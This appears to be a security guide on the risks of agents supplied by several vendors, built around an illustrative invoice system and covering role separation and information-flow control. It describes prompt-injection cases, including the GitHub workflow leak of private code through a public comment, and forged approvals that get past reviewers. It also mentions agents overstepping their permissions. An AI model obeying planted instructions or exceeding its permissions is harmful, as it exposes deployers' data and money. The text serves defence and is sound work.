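A deployer can protect its own copy of a credential and still lose control of it if someone steals a vendor's copy. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. It passed information to other systems, especially the customer-records platform Salesforce, and held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts on them. In August 2025, an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift's owner, Salesloft, to take data from those accounts.

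The intrusion had begun months earlier, according to Salesloft's preliminary findings from an investigation by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The Record reports that the intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded material from several code repositories and added a guest user. The intruder later got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' other services. CyberScoop pointed out that when Salesloft published these findings in September, it still had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

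Google's threat researchers published the main technical account of what the intruder did with the tokens, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It reports that the thefts from Salesforce began as early as 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. The intruder first counted the accounts, users and support cases in a customer's system, then exported large volumes of data and searched it for passwords and keys that could open other systems, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. The intruder did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid.

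Drift's other connections made the damage harder to contain. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Salesloft said then that customers who had not connected Salesforce were unaffected. Google later found that the intruder had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Google told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the stolen tokens also covered Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

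Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though this figure may include some that lost nothing. After Salesloft's update, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September, a count that leaves out any that stayed silent. The 22 included the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments* describes these two companies' losses as business contact information and details of support cases.

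The intruder bypassed the chat agent and used its authority directly. Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack, quoted by Krebs on Security, uses the term "authorization sprawl" for the legitimate access that attackers exploit this way. He says such attacks often go undetected because the attacker uses only access a user already has.

Narrow permissions still helped some customers. The email tokens opened only the Workspace accounts that a customer had connected to Drift, so the intruder could not use them to read anyone else's mail in the same company.

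An inventory should record which credentials each vendor stores, what each credential gives access to and how to revoke it. Drift customers without this information had to find out what their staff had connected, sometimes years earlier, before they could act on Google's warning.

In the invoice system, vendors A to D would each hold a copy of the shared key if they ran their components on their own servers. If each vendor has a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. Any one theft would expose all eight actions. Separate keys would not make a theft less likely, but a thief who stole vendor A's key would get only the Reader's permissions.

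### Changes the deployer does not see

A vendor can change how a component behaves without changing its credentials, most obviously by putting a new model behind the same product name. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that suppliers may know about updates and emerging risks in their products that the companies building on them don't. Anthropic's replays of the GitHub incident showed that models differ widely in how readily they overstep, so a new model could make a component much riskier, and a review that looked only at permissions would miss the change.

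Some products give the customer little choice of model. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze agents, which companies use for sales and marketing, select their model automatically from OpenAI's range. Nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let customers choose among several providers' models. That gives the deployer more control, but it also lets one of its own administrators swap the model by changing a setting.

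A new default can have a similar effect. If vendor C switched on agent discovery in an update, the Records agent might begin to call agents that the firm had never connected to it, even though its own permissions had not changed.

The deployer's staff also make changes that nobody reviews. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading data, then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. The team adds write access, often more than the new job needs, without reconsidering the role. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

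To notice changes like these, the firm can keep a dated record of each component's model version, prompt, tools and settings, and regularly compare it with what is running. Where a vendor offers fixed model versions, the firm can choose one and test the next before moving to it. It can also ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of new models and defaults. If a vendor offers neither, the firm has to assume that the component may change at any time and rely on limits it controls itself, such as the permissions on its bank account.

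### What vendors disclose

Much of the inventory depends on information that vendors often leave out of their public documents. Staufer and colleagues examined what the developers of the 30 agents in their index had disclosed by 31 December 2025. They recorded 45 items for each agent from public sources, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index covers only general-purpose products, so an invoice reader like vendor A's would not qualify.

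The index records documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents, mostly developer tools and agents that operate a web browser. The 13 enterprise agents are the most similar to the invoice system's components. For seven of them, the vendor described guardrails that customers could set up but documented no sandboxing or containment. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety and evaluation entries were empty.

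An empty entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing. The researchers wrote "None found" if they could not find public information and "None" if they had confirmed that a feature was absent. They did not test the products, so a safeguard they recorded may also work badly. Vendors may share more with customers under a confidentiality agreement, so deployers have reason to ask about any "None found" entry before signing a contract.

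Access controls were somewhat better documented, although the customer often has to configure them. Eight agents, mainly consumer products, came with limits on what their tools could do. The AI Agent Index's entry for ServiceNow, *AI Agents*, reports that customers can define who may discover or run an agent and which data it can use. It also reports that it was unclear what guardrails the platform applies in the background, and that no information on sandboxing was found.

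The ServiceNow entry also shows why the inventory needs a separate field for each component's technical identity. Every ServiceNow installation identifies itself to other websites with the same text, "ServiceNow/1.0", so a site's owner can't use it to tell an agent from any other part of the platform, or one customer's agent from another's. If vendor C's platform worked this way, the firm would need to give the Records agent its own credential in order to recognise the agent's requests outside the platform.

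The deployer can fill in the entries on credentials and calls by checking its own systems, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to fill in the entries on models, defaults and isolation.

### What EU law requires suppliers to share

Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act will require some vendors to cooperate when high-risk systems are involved. These include many uses of AI in employment, education and credit assessment, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act places most duties on a system's provider, which is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that assembles its own hiring system from several vendors' components can therefore be a provider.

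*Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires in paragraph 4 that the provider have a written agreement with each third party that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers that make tools or components public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

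These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, technical standards and national oversight bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the law firm Steptoe, and Article 25 is in Section 3. The new date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, is 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (FPF, 2026). For AI in products under EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review.

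Paying suppliers' invoices is probably not a high-risk use, so the firm in the example could not rely on Article 25 even after those dates. It could still ask for the same information in its contracts. If the firm adapted the Planner to rank job applicants, it would take on the duties of a provider, as does any company that changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the inventory should record any such restriction in a vendor's terms.

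Article 25 is hard to apply to systems with many agents. Schnurr points out that the provider may not know who supplies its vendors, and that an agent may connect to an outside web service only while it is running. The owner of that service may not know that a high-risk system depends on it. He proposes that each company make agreements with its direct suppliers, which would collect what they need from their own suppliers. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider for the high-risk system.

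The first proposal is workable because it follows existing contracts. Under the second, the provider would depend on what its direct suppliers can obtain, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not specify what companies further up the chain owe one another. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrower duty, and Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind his paper, although Schnurr takes full responsibility for the conclusions. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms that settle some of these obligations. Meanwhile, a deployer can ask each vendor to name the models and services behind its component and to give notice when they change.

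## Dividing the work into roles

With one shared key, the invoice system allows all 40 pairs of component and action. The firm can remove most of them by allowing each component only the actions its job needs. For the dangerous cases, the rule is that no model that reads untrusted material should also be able to commit a consequential action. Untrusted material is anything an outsider can write, such as an invoice, an email or a web page. An action is consequential if the firm cannot easily undo it, like a bank transfer, or if other components will rely on the result, like a change to a supplier's account number.

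The rule is meant to limit the damage when planted instructions work, as they sometimes will. An outsider who takes over the model that reads invoices can do little with it except read invoices.

### Reading, planning, acting, checking and approving

A task like paying an invoice divides into five roles, each with its own permissions.

A model in the reader role opens untrusted material and extracts the facts the task needs, such as an invoice number and an amount. It is the first model exposed to any instructions planted in that material, so the deployer should assume an outsider may control its output. A reader must never have permission to change records, spend money or send messages, since a single email can leak whatever it has read.

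A planner acts as the orchestrator, working out the steps and assigning them to the other components. Because they follow its assignments, it has a lot of influence even without tools. It must never hold the credentials of the components it directs, because it could then do their work itself and the division into roles would no longer limit what it could do.

An actor makes one kind of change, such as drafting a payment. It must never read raw messages or web pages, or hold the further permission that would let its change cause a loss. For example, an actor that drafts payments can't also release them.

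A checker compares a proposed action with evidence that it looks up itself. It must never be able to alter the proposal, because it would then have helped write a version that nobody has checked.

An approver decides whether a consequential action goes ahead. For payments, the approver should be a person. The approver must not write the proposals, and no component may hold the approver's login.

No component should be able to widen its own permissions either. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that enforces this for every agent. An agent can grant permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself. The system also gives developers the option of having one agent build a program and another run it without being able to change it.

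### What six cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) recommends a similar division. Six agencies from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre; the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK; and the US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, covers agents built on language models and is intended for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

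One of its hypothetical scenarios resembles the invoice system. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action comes from a trusted identity.

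Dividing the agent's work into roles would limit this attack. A compromised tool would expose only the permissions of the role that used it, which would not include approving payments.

The agencies recommend defining roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries between them and an expiry date on delegated authority. These roles correspond to the planner, the reader and the actor. The guidance does not list which permissions each role may hold. It names no role for checking or approving actions, although it recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The agencies also tell organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges and to run them where they cannot write to the logs.

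Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers, taken as a whole, is neither. The firm can get closer to the advice by letting models prepare payments and leaving the steps that could lose money to people. On a strict reading, the models' work would still be sensitive because they see suppliers' account numbers. But ASD's ACSC and its partners also explain how to approve an agent's high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go beyond this advice.

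### Six permissions out of forty

Applied to the illustrative invoice system, the roles produce this table:

| Action | Reader | Planner | Records agent | Payment agent | Checker | Outside the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Send mail | – | – | – | – | – | Accounts staff |
| Read a supplier's record | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Edit bank details | – | – | – | – | – | Accounts staff |
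| Read a purchase order | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Draft a payment | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Release a payment | – | – | – | – | – | The Approver |
| Write to the audit log | – | – | – | – | – | The enforcement point |

Six of the 40 pairs remain. When an invoice arrives, the Reader extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. The Planner requests the supplier's record and the purchase order from the Records agent, then requests a draft payment from the Payment agent. The draft directs the money to the account on file, even if the invoice lists a different one. The Checker retrieves the record and the purchase order independently of the Records agent and compares them with the draft. The Approver then releases the payment or refuses it.

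The Planner has no entry in the table because assigning work is not one of the eight actions, but it can still mislead the components it assigns work to. The table covers only what each component can do directly, so a later test must check what one role can get another to do.

The biggest change is to the Records agent, which can no longer edit bank details. A forged letter can now at most lead to a request to a member of staff, who phones the supplier on a known number. If 30 suppliers a month change banks and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take five hours a month.

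*AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes controls that remove a route to an action from controls that add a necessary participant to the route. Removing the models' permission to edit bank details is the first kind, so no model can now edit them. Adding the Checker is the second kind, so a bad draft can still reach the Approver if somebody misleads the Checker too.

The enforcement point logs each request when it decides on it, so a component cannot omit its own requests or add entries under another component's name, as all five could with the shared key.

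### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation of duties prevents anyone from ever holding certain combinations of roles. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines each rule by a set of roles and a number *n*, where no user may have *n* or more roles from the set. If one role lets people request spending and another lets them approve it, setting *n* to 2 prevents anyone from having both. An organisation with four purchasing roles might set *n* to 3, so that a person can have any two but no more.

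According to Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, rules against combining roles are meant to ensure that no group smaller than a chosen size holds every permission a sensitive task needs. Such a rule achieves nothing if a single role includes all those permissions. This can happen when an administrator first sets up the role, or later, when somebody adds a permission to it.

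Reviewers should therefore check the permissions and not just the role names. Li and colleagues prove that this check is computationally hard in general, so it may become slow in a system with many roles. With five components and eight actions, a person can do it by hand. Paying a forger requires at least drafting a payment and releasing it. No model can release a payment, so even all five models together lack the permissions to pay a forger.

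Dynamic separation allows one person or component to hold both roles but not to use both on the same case. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a four-step purchase taken from Clark and Wilson's 1987 work on commercial security. The steps are ordering the goods, recording the invoice and matching it to the order, verifying the delivery, and authorising payment. Requiring a different person for each step may be excessive, so the company might instead require at least three people and bar whoever placed an order from authorising payment for it. The system keeps a history of each order and checks it before every step.

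Static separation can fail when permissions change if the system keeps no history of who performed each step. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob places an order, loses permission to order, and then gains permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. This is more likely with agents, because an administrator or a script can change an agent's permissions between two steps of the same task.

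The choice of case matters as well. Suppose the invoice firm is small, and its two accounts clerks both edit bank details and approve payments. If the system keeps a history for each invoice, a clerk could change a supplier's account on Monday and approve that supplier's new invoice on Tuesday without the change appearing in the invoice's history. The case therefore has to be the supplier, so that whoever last changed the bank details cannot approve a payment to that account.

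Deployers need to be careful with the word "dynamic" in product descriptions. Ferraiolo and colleagues use it for a rule that nobody may activate two conflicting roles in the same session. For example, a cashier who is also a supervisor must leave one role before taking up the other. Li and colleagues object that this rule serves least privilege but does not separate duties. An agent could draft a payment in one session and approve it in the next. Deployers should ask the vendor whether its product keeps a history of each case across sessions.

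Static rules can also block legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) examines a check that removes one permission from every forbidden pair before a task starts. When applied to all of a department's permissions, the check removed some that tasks needed, because it could not determine which permission in a pair a task would use. The paper recommends fixing each role's maximum permissions in advance, narrowing them to the task, and blocking forbidden pairs while the task runs. The invoice firm's ban on models releasing payments should still be static, since no invoice requires an exception.

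Both kinds of separation depend on knowing who counts as a different party. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis for the point that people can't approve their own requests, but agents can by sending them through one another. Two copies of one agent have different names in the log but may behave almost identically. If they are treated as independent parties in the history, the agent can approve its own work.

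### Choosing a vendor for each role

Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend that human organisations give the separate steps to people with different skills or divergent interests, which makes collusion less likely. A deployer can do something similar by using models from different vendors for roles that are supposed to catch each other's mistakes.

Giving one vendor two separated roles can undo the separation even if every permission is correct. The same planted text may mislead both components, and an intruder at the vendor could obtain both sets of credentials. Vendor B's model can safely run both the Planner and the Payment agent only because neither can release money and vendor D supplies the Checker. The Checker must also not run on vendor B's model.

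*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often pairs of agents failed to meet set requirements on the same tasks. When both agents used the same model, one failed 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the roughly 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Failures were less closely linked when the agents' models came from different vendors, but they were still far from independent, perhaps because some tasks are hard for every model. The study tested ordinary tasks rather than attacks, so it doesn't show how often one planted instruction would mislead both agents.

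Using a different vendor's model for the Checker is therefore worthwhile but does not make the Checker independent. The evidence it uses matters too. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) found in a simulation that separate sources of evidence reduced joint failures even when all the reviewers used the same model. This is a reason to let the Checker look up the purchase order itself.

Each role also calls for different qualities in a vendor. For the Reader, the firm might compare how accurately products extract figures and how well they resist planted text. For the Payment agent, the firm should care more about whether the product accepts a credential limited to drafting and lets the firm keep the model version fixed. The Approver's screen should come from the bank or the firm itself, because a vendor that supplied both the drafts and the screen could misreport what the Approver was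 releasing.

Vendor separation matters most between the components that propose a payment and the one that checks it. Using a different vendor for every role would go too far, because each additional vendor may store another credential that someone can steal and gives the firm another product to monitor.

### When the reviewer is compromised

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if an attacker controls the component that reviews a request. Their system had four parts. A Supervisor, an ordinary program, passed each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieved information, a Validator approved or refused the request, and an Executor carried it out on a database built from the headers of 1,000 real emails. The Researcher and the Validator used the same open model, a version of Google's Gemma.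 The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each set-up three times.

In one attack, a program that forged an approval for everything replaced the Validator. Without further checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. When the Executor had to verify a signed token for the task and check with a separate program, the policy oracle, whether the policy permitted the action, it carried out none of the unsafe tasks, although the Validator was just as compromised.

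The researchers also tested the two checks separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks, against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy oracle alone stopped every unsafe task, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign a forged approval. Tokens may still help against an attacker who lacks the key, but the study did not test this.

The perfect score is little evidence of how well a real policy would work. In the main runs, the policy matched the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so the oracle had to refuse every unsafe one. They repeated the experiment with a handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe task went through. But the same group wrote the list and the labels, and the two agreed on all 60 tasks. A deployer's own policy will contain mistakes. The experiment does establish that an Executor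 with its own source of permission does not have to trust the reviewer.

In the other attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval. The Validator did not approve any unsafe tasks as a result, but the fabricated approval led it to refuse 49.1% of the safe tasks with the checks on. Safin and colleagues then added an Observer, a model that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator saw them. Refusals of safe tasks fell to 7.4%. The Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy oracle stopped them.

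The Observer could neither approve nor block anything, so adding it created no new route to the database. Its success may not carry over to subtler attacks, because the fabricated approvals were conspicuous. The study used one model throughout, so it cannot show whether a mixture of vendors' models would have done better.

Jing tested a related design against an agent that tries to get forbidden commands past the controls. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the record. With no controls, 98.3% of 117 disguised commands succeeded. The divided system reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. Some of the commands that got past the gate used file paths written in unusual ways, which the sandbox could catch because it restricted where a program could write. The 7.7% figure comes partly from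 a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the commands against the real sandbox, the overall rate was similar, but the results for individual commands often differed.

### The cost of fixed roles

One objection to roles is that they multiply when permissions depend on the details of each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes role membership as too coarse for decisions about individual tool calls. A support assistant's permissions, for example, should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. If the invoice firm wrote a separate role for each combination of three currencies, four payment limits and five subsidiaries, the Payment agent alone would need 60 roles. The firm can avoid this by using one role to set the agent's maximum permissions and checking the currency, amount and subsidiary of each payment.

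Dividing the work can also make a system slower and more expensive, because several models may handle a task that one handled before. But not every role needs a model. Safin and colleagues' Supervisor was an ordinary program, and so was Jing's gate, which used no model tokens. Controls can also block legitimate work. Jing's full system blocked six of 54 ordinary tasks, which he attributes to the gate and the sandbox allowing different folders. Better settings could prevent some of these errors while keeping the roles separate.

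Open-ended tasks are a more serious difficulty. The steps for paying an invoice are known in advance, but a programmer fixing a bug may not know what to do next until the latest test has run. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested undivided and divided agents on 232 software bugs. An undivided agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of them but followed planted instructions in 97% of attacks. Under a strict division, one agent could read the bug reports and another could change the code, but the two could not communicate. No attack succeeded, but the agents fixed no bugs. This is an extreme case, since the agent that could change the code never learned what the bug report said.

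A looser division did much better. Hu and colleagues let the reading agent send hints of up to 100 characters, and had a detector screen each hint for planted instructions. The pair then fixed 62.5% of the bugs, at roughly double the cost per bug. None of the standard attacks succeeded, but 4.7% of attacks designed specifically for this system did.

The results were less even on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks. CaMeL, an earlier design that plans a task before it reads any untrusted data, completed 30.9% of them, compared with 61.9% for an undivided agent. Hu and colleagues had allowed CaMeL fewer retries, which lowered its score from about 35%. Their design completed 62.9% overall, but on tasks involving the chat service Slack it scored 66.7%, compared with 90.5% for the undivided agent.

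Some tasks may not divide well, even with hints. The deployer can then use a single agent and run it in an environment where it cannot take the consequential action. For example, a coding agent can read bug reports and edit a separate copy of the code, with no network access or production credentials, while a person decides whether its changes go into the real product.

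## Deciding which outputs a component may act on

The role table lets the Payment agent draft payments. Each draft needs a supplier, an amount and an account number, which the agent gets from other parts of the system. If a forger supplied one of these, the payment will be wrong even if every component kept to its role. So the firm also needs rules about which values may trigger an action and which may fill in its details.

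Information-flow control decides which outputs a component may act on by attaching labels to data. Software carries the labels as programs copy and combine the data, then checks them before an action takes effect. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's work in 1976 and argues that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as from content. For example, a filter that searches for suspicious wording would let a forger's account number through because the number looks like any other.

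### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An integrity label records how far the system may trust a value, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) bases integrity on the sources that influenced the data and confidentiality on who may observe it. Data needs both labels because they can differ. A public web page is untrusted but not secret, while a supplier's record in the accounting platform is trusted and secret.

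Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define how labels combine. Let W(*x*) be the set of people who could have written a value *x*, and R(*x*) the set of people allowed to read it. If a program makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

W(*z*) = W(*x*) ∪ W(*y*)

R(*z*) = R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*)

When data are combined, the set of possible writers can only grow, and the set of permitted readers can only shrink. Suppose purchasing staff, accounts staff and the Approver may read a purchase order, but only accounts staff and the Approver may read a supplier's record. Then purchasing staff may not read a draft payment that uses both. With two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, a combination is untrusted if any part of it is.

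Language models make it harder to decide which outputs a component may act on, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt shaped the answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt, so if the prompt includes one email from a stranger, the whole answer is labeled untrusted.

Their system checks two rules before it runs a tool. A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted data led to it and supplied its arguments (the values passed to the tool). Information may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel may also read the information. The first rule can be looser for harmless arguments. When an agent sends a message, for example, the choice to send it and the recipient must come from trusted data, but the text may come from a web search.

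The deployer has to decide which arguments are sensitive. It also has to prevent the models from assigning the labels, since a misled model could mislabel its own output. Costa and colleagues wrapped each tool in ordinary code that labels the data as the tool reads it.

### One payment, value by value

Suppose an invoice for €4,200 arrives by email in the illustrative invoice system. The firm could treat its contents like this:

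| Value | Source | Label on arrival | Condition for using it in a draft payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The supplier's record | Trusted | None; the firm ignores any account number on the invoice |
| Amount | The invoice | Untrusted | It equals the amount on the purchase order |
| Supplier | The invoice | Untrusted | It is on the supplier list and matches the purchase order |
| Invoice number | The invoice | Untrusted | It has the right format and the firm has not paid it before |
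| Covering note | The invoice | Untrusted | It never goes into the draft |

The supplier's record can be labeled trusted only because the Records agent can no longer edit bank details. If it could, a forged letter might lead it to enter a false account number in a record labeled trusted.

The amount starts out untrusted because the sender chose it. An ordinary program compares it with the purchase order and, if the two agree, changes its label to trusted. This is an endorsement, a defined check after which the system may treat a low-trust value as more trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement as applying to selected data for a defined purpose. Here the match makes the amount acceptable for this payment. It does not make the rest of the invoice trustworthy. (The equivalent exception for secrets is declassification, which permits a specified release.)

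Requiring an exact match leaves the sender with little influence beyond whether the payment goes ahead. Allowing a tolerance gives the sender more. If the firm accepts a 2% difference to allow for delivery charges, a supplier can add €84 to this invoice without failing the check. On 200 such invoices a month, that would come to €16,800.

The supplier's name also needs to be checked, because it determines which record the system opens. Someone who sends a fake invoice in a real supplier's name cannot redirect the money, but could cause the firm to pay that supplier for goods that have not arrived. Matching the name to an open purchase order makes this harder, and checking that the goods have arrived would make it harder still.

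### Private code in a public comment

A 2026 vulnerability in GitHub's Agentic Workflows shows why an agent needs both kinds of label. The feature lets developers describe a repository task in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that on 7 July the security company Noma disclosed the vulnerability, which could expose private code. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* adds that an attacker did not need to authenticate.

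InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma tested. It started when somebody assigned an issue (a bug report or request posted on a project's page). The agent read the issue, and it could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post a comment. In a public repository, Noma's researchers posted an issue that looked like a routine internal request. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reports that the agent then read a file in a private repository and published it in a comment under the issue.

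Each of the agent's permissions had a plausible use, but it was dangerous to give one agent untrusted input, private data and a public output. Either of the two rules would have stopped the leak. The first would have prevented the issue, which was untrusted, from leading the agent to publish anything. The confidentiality rule would have blocked the comment because anybody could read it, while only members of the organisation were permitted to read the file. This rule would have worked even if the model had been completely deceived.

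Whoever set up the workflow could also have prevented the leak by limiting the agent to the repository where the issue appeared. GitHub was responsible for the built-in safeguards, which the issue got past. Noma sells AI security and its disclosure was a demonstration, but the company published the workflow run so others could check it.

The combination also occurs in agents other than GitHub's own. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, observed injection attempts against AI workflows from several vendors. It advises treating a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and also has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate externally.

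### Typed fields from a quarantined model

Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains that a privileged model sees only trusted instructions and chooses the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no privileged tools. The invoice firm's Reader is a quarantined model.

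The Reader's output is still untrusted, and a sentence planted in an invoice could pass through it to the Planner. Typed fields mostly prevent this. The deployer specifies the form of the answer, such as a number for the amount and one of three codes for the currency. Software then prevents the model from producing anything else, a technique called constrained decoding.

The benefit depends on how much information a field can carry. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight categories at most three. A 100-character text field with a 64-character alphabet can carry up to 600 bits, enough for an instruction. Costa and colleagues add each value's type to its label, so that a policy can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block untrusted text.

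A small set of options is safe to endorse only if the firm would let an outsider pick any of them. Sorting emails into "invoice", "reminder" and "other" passes this test, but adding "urgent, pay without a purchase order" would make it fail. A value can also have the right type and still be wrong. €42,000 is as valid a number as €4,200, so the amount must still be matched to the purchase order.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an idea of how much protection separating the models provides without labels. It examines 144 pairs of task and attack from the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so a plan made in advance generally defeats it. In the other 47, the legitimate plan already contained enough for the attack to succeed. A forged account number on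 an invoice is the same kind of attack as these 47, because the firm was going to make a payment anyway.

### CaMeL

CaMeL extends the dual-LLM pattern by having the privileged model write its whole plan as a program. For an invoice, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the firm's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that reads the message, extracts the fields, looks up the supplier, compares the amounts and drafts the payment.
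2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores each result in a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program reaches the invoice, the quarantined model extracts the fields.
4. The interpreter records which sources each variable depends on and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the deployer's policies.

Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step. CaMeL also works with an unmodified model (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025), so deployers can use it with vendors' models they cannot inspect.

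A fixed plan does not protect the arguments passed to its tool calls. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked a CaMeL agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had planted a different ID in the message, so CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A policy that required a trusted ID would have stopped this, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, because the message was the only source for the ID.

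Policies can therefore stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished but completed 18 of 48 ordinary runs with each model. With policies off, it completed 32 and 34, and a few attacks succeeded. Two of the successful attacks were on a task that required the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which defeated the purpose of planning in advance.

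*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports similar results for CaMeL across all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (about 30%, close to Hu and colleagues' result), compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

The interpreter also misses some leaks. Garby and colleagues found that it raises a variable's label if the program changes the variable because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason, so someone who sees the unchanged value can still learn something about the secret. This is harder to exploit than an ordinary planted instruction because the attacker first needs the plan to contain suitable code.

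### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. To stay safe, it stores any tool result that would make the conversation untrusted in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool or ask a quarantined model to extract something from the contents.

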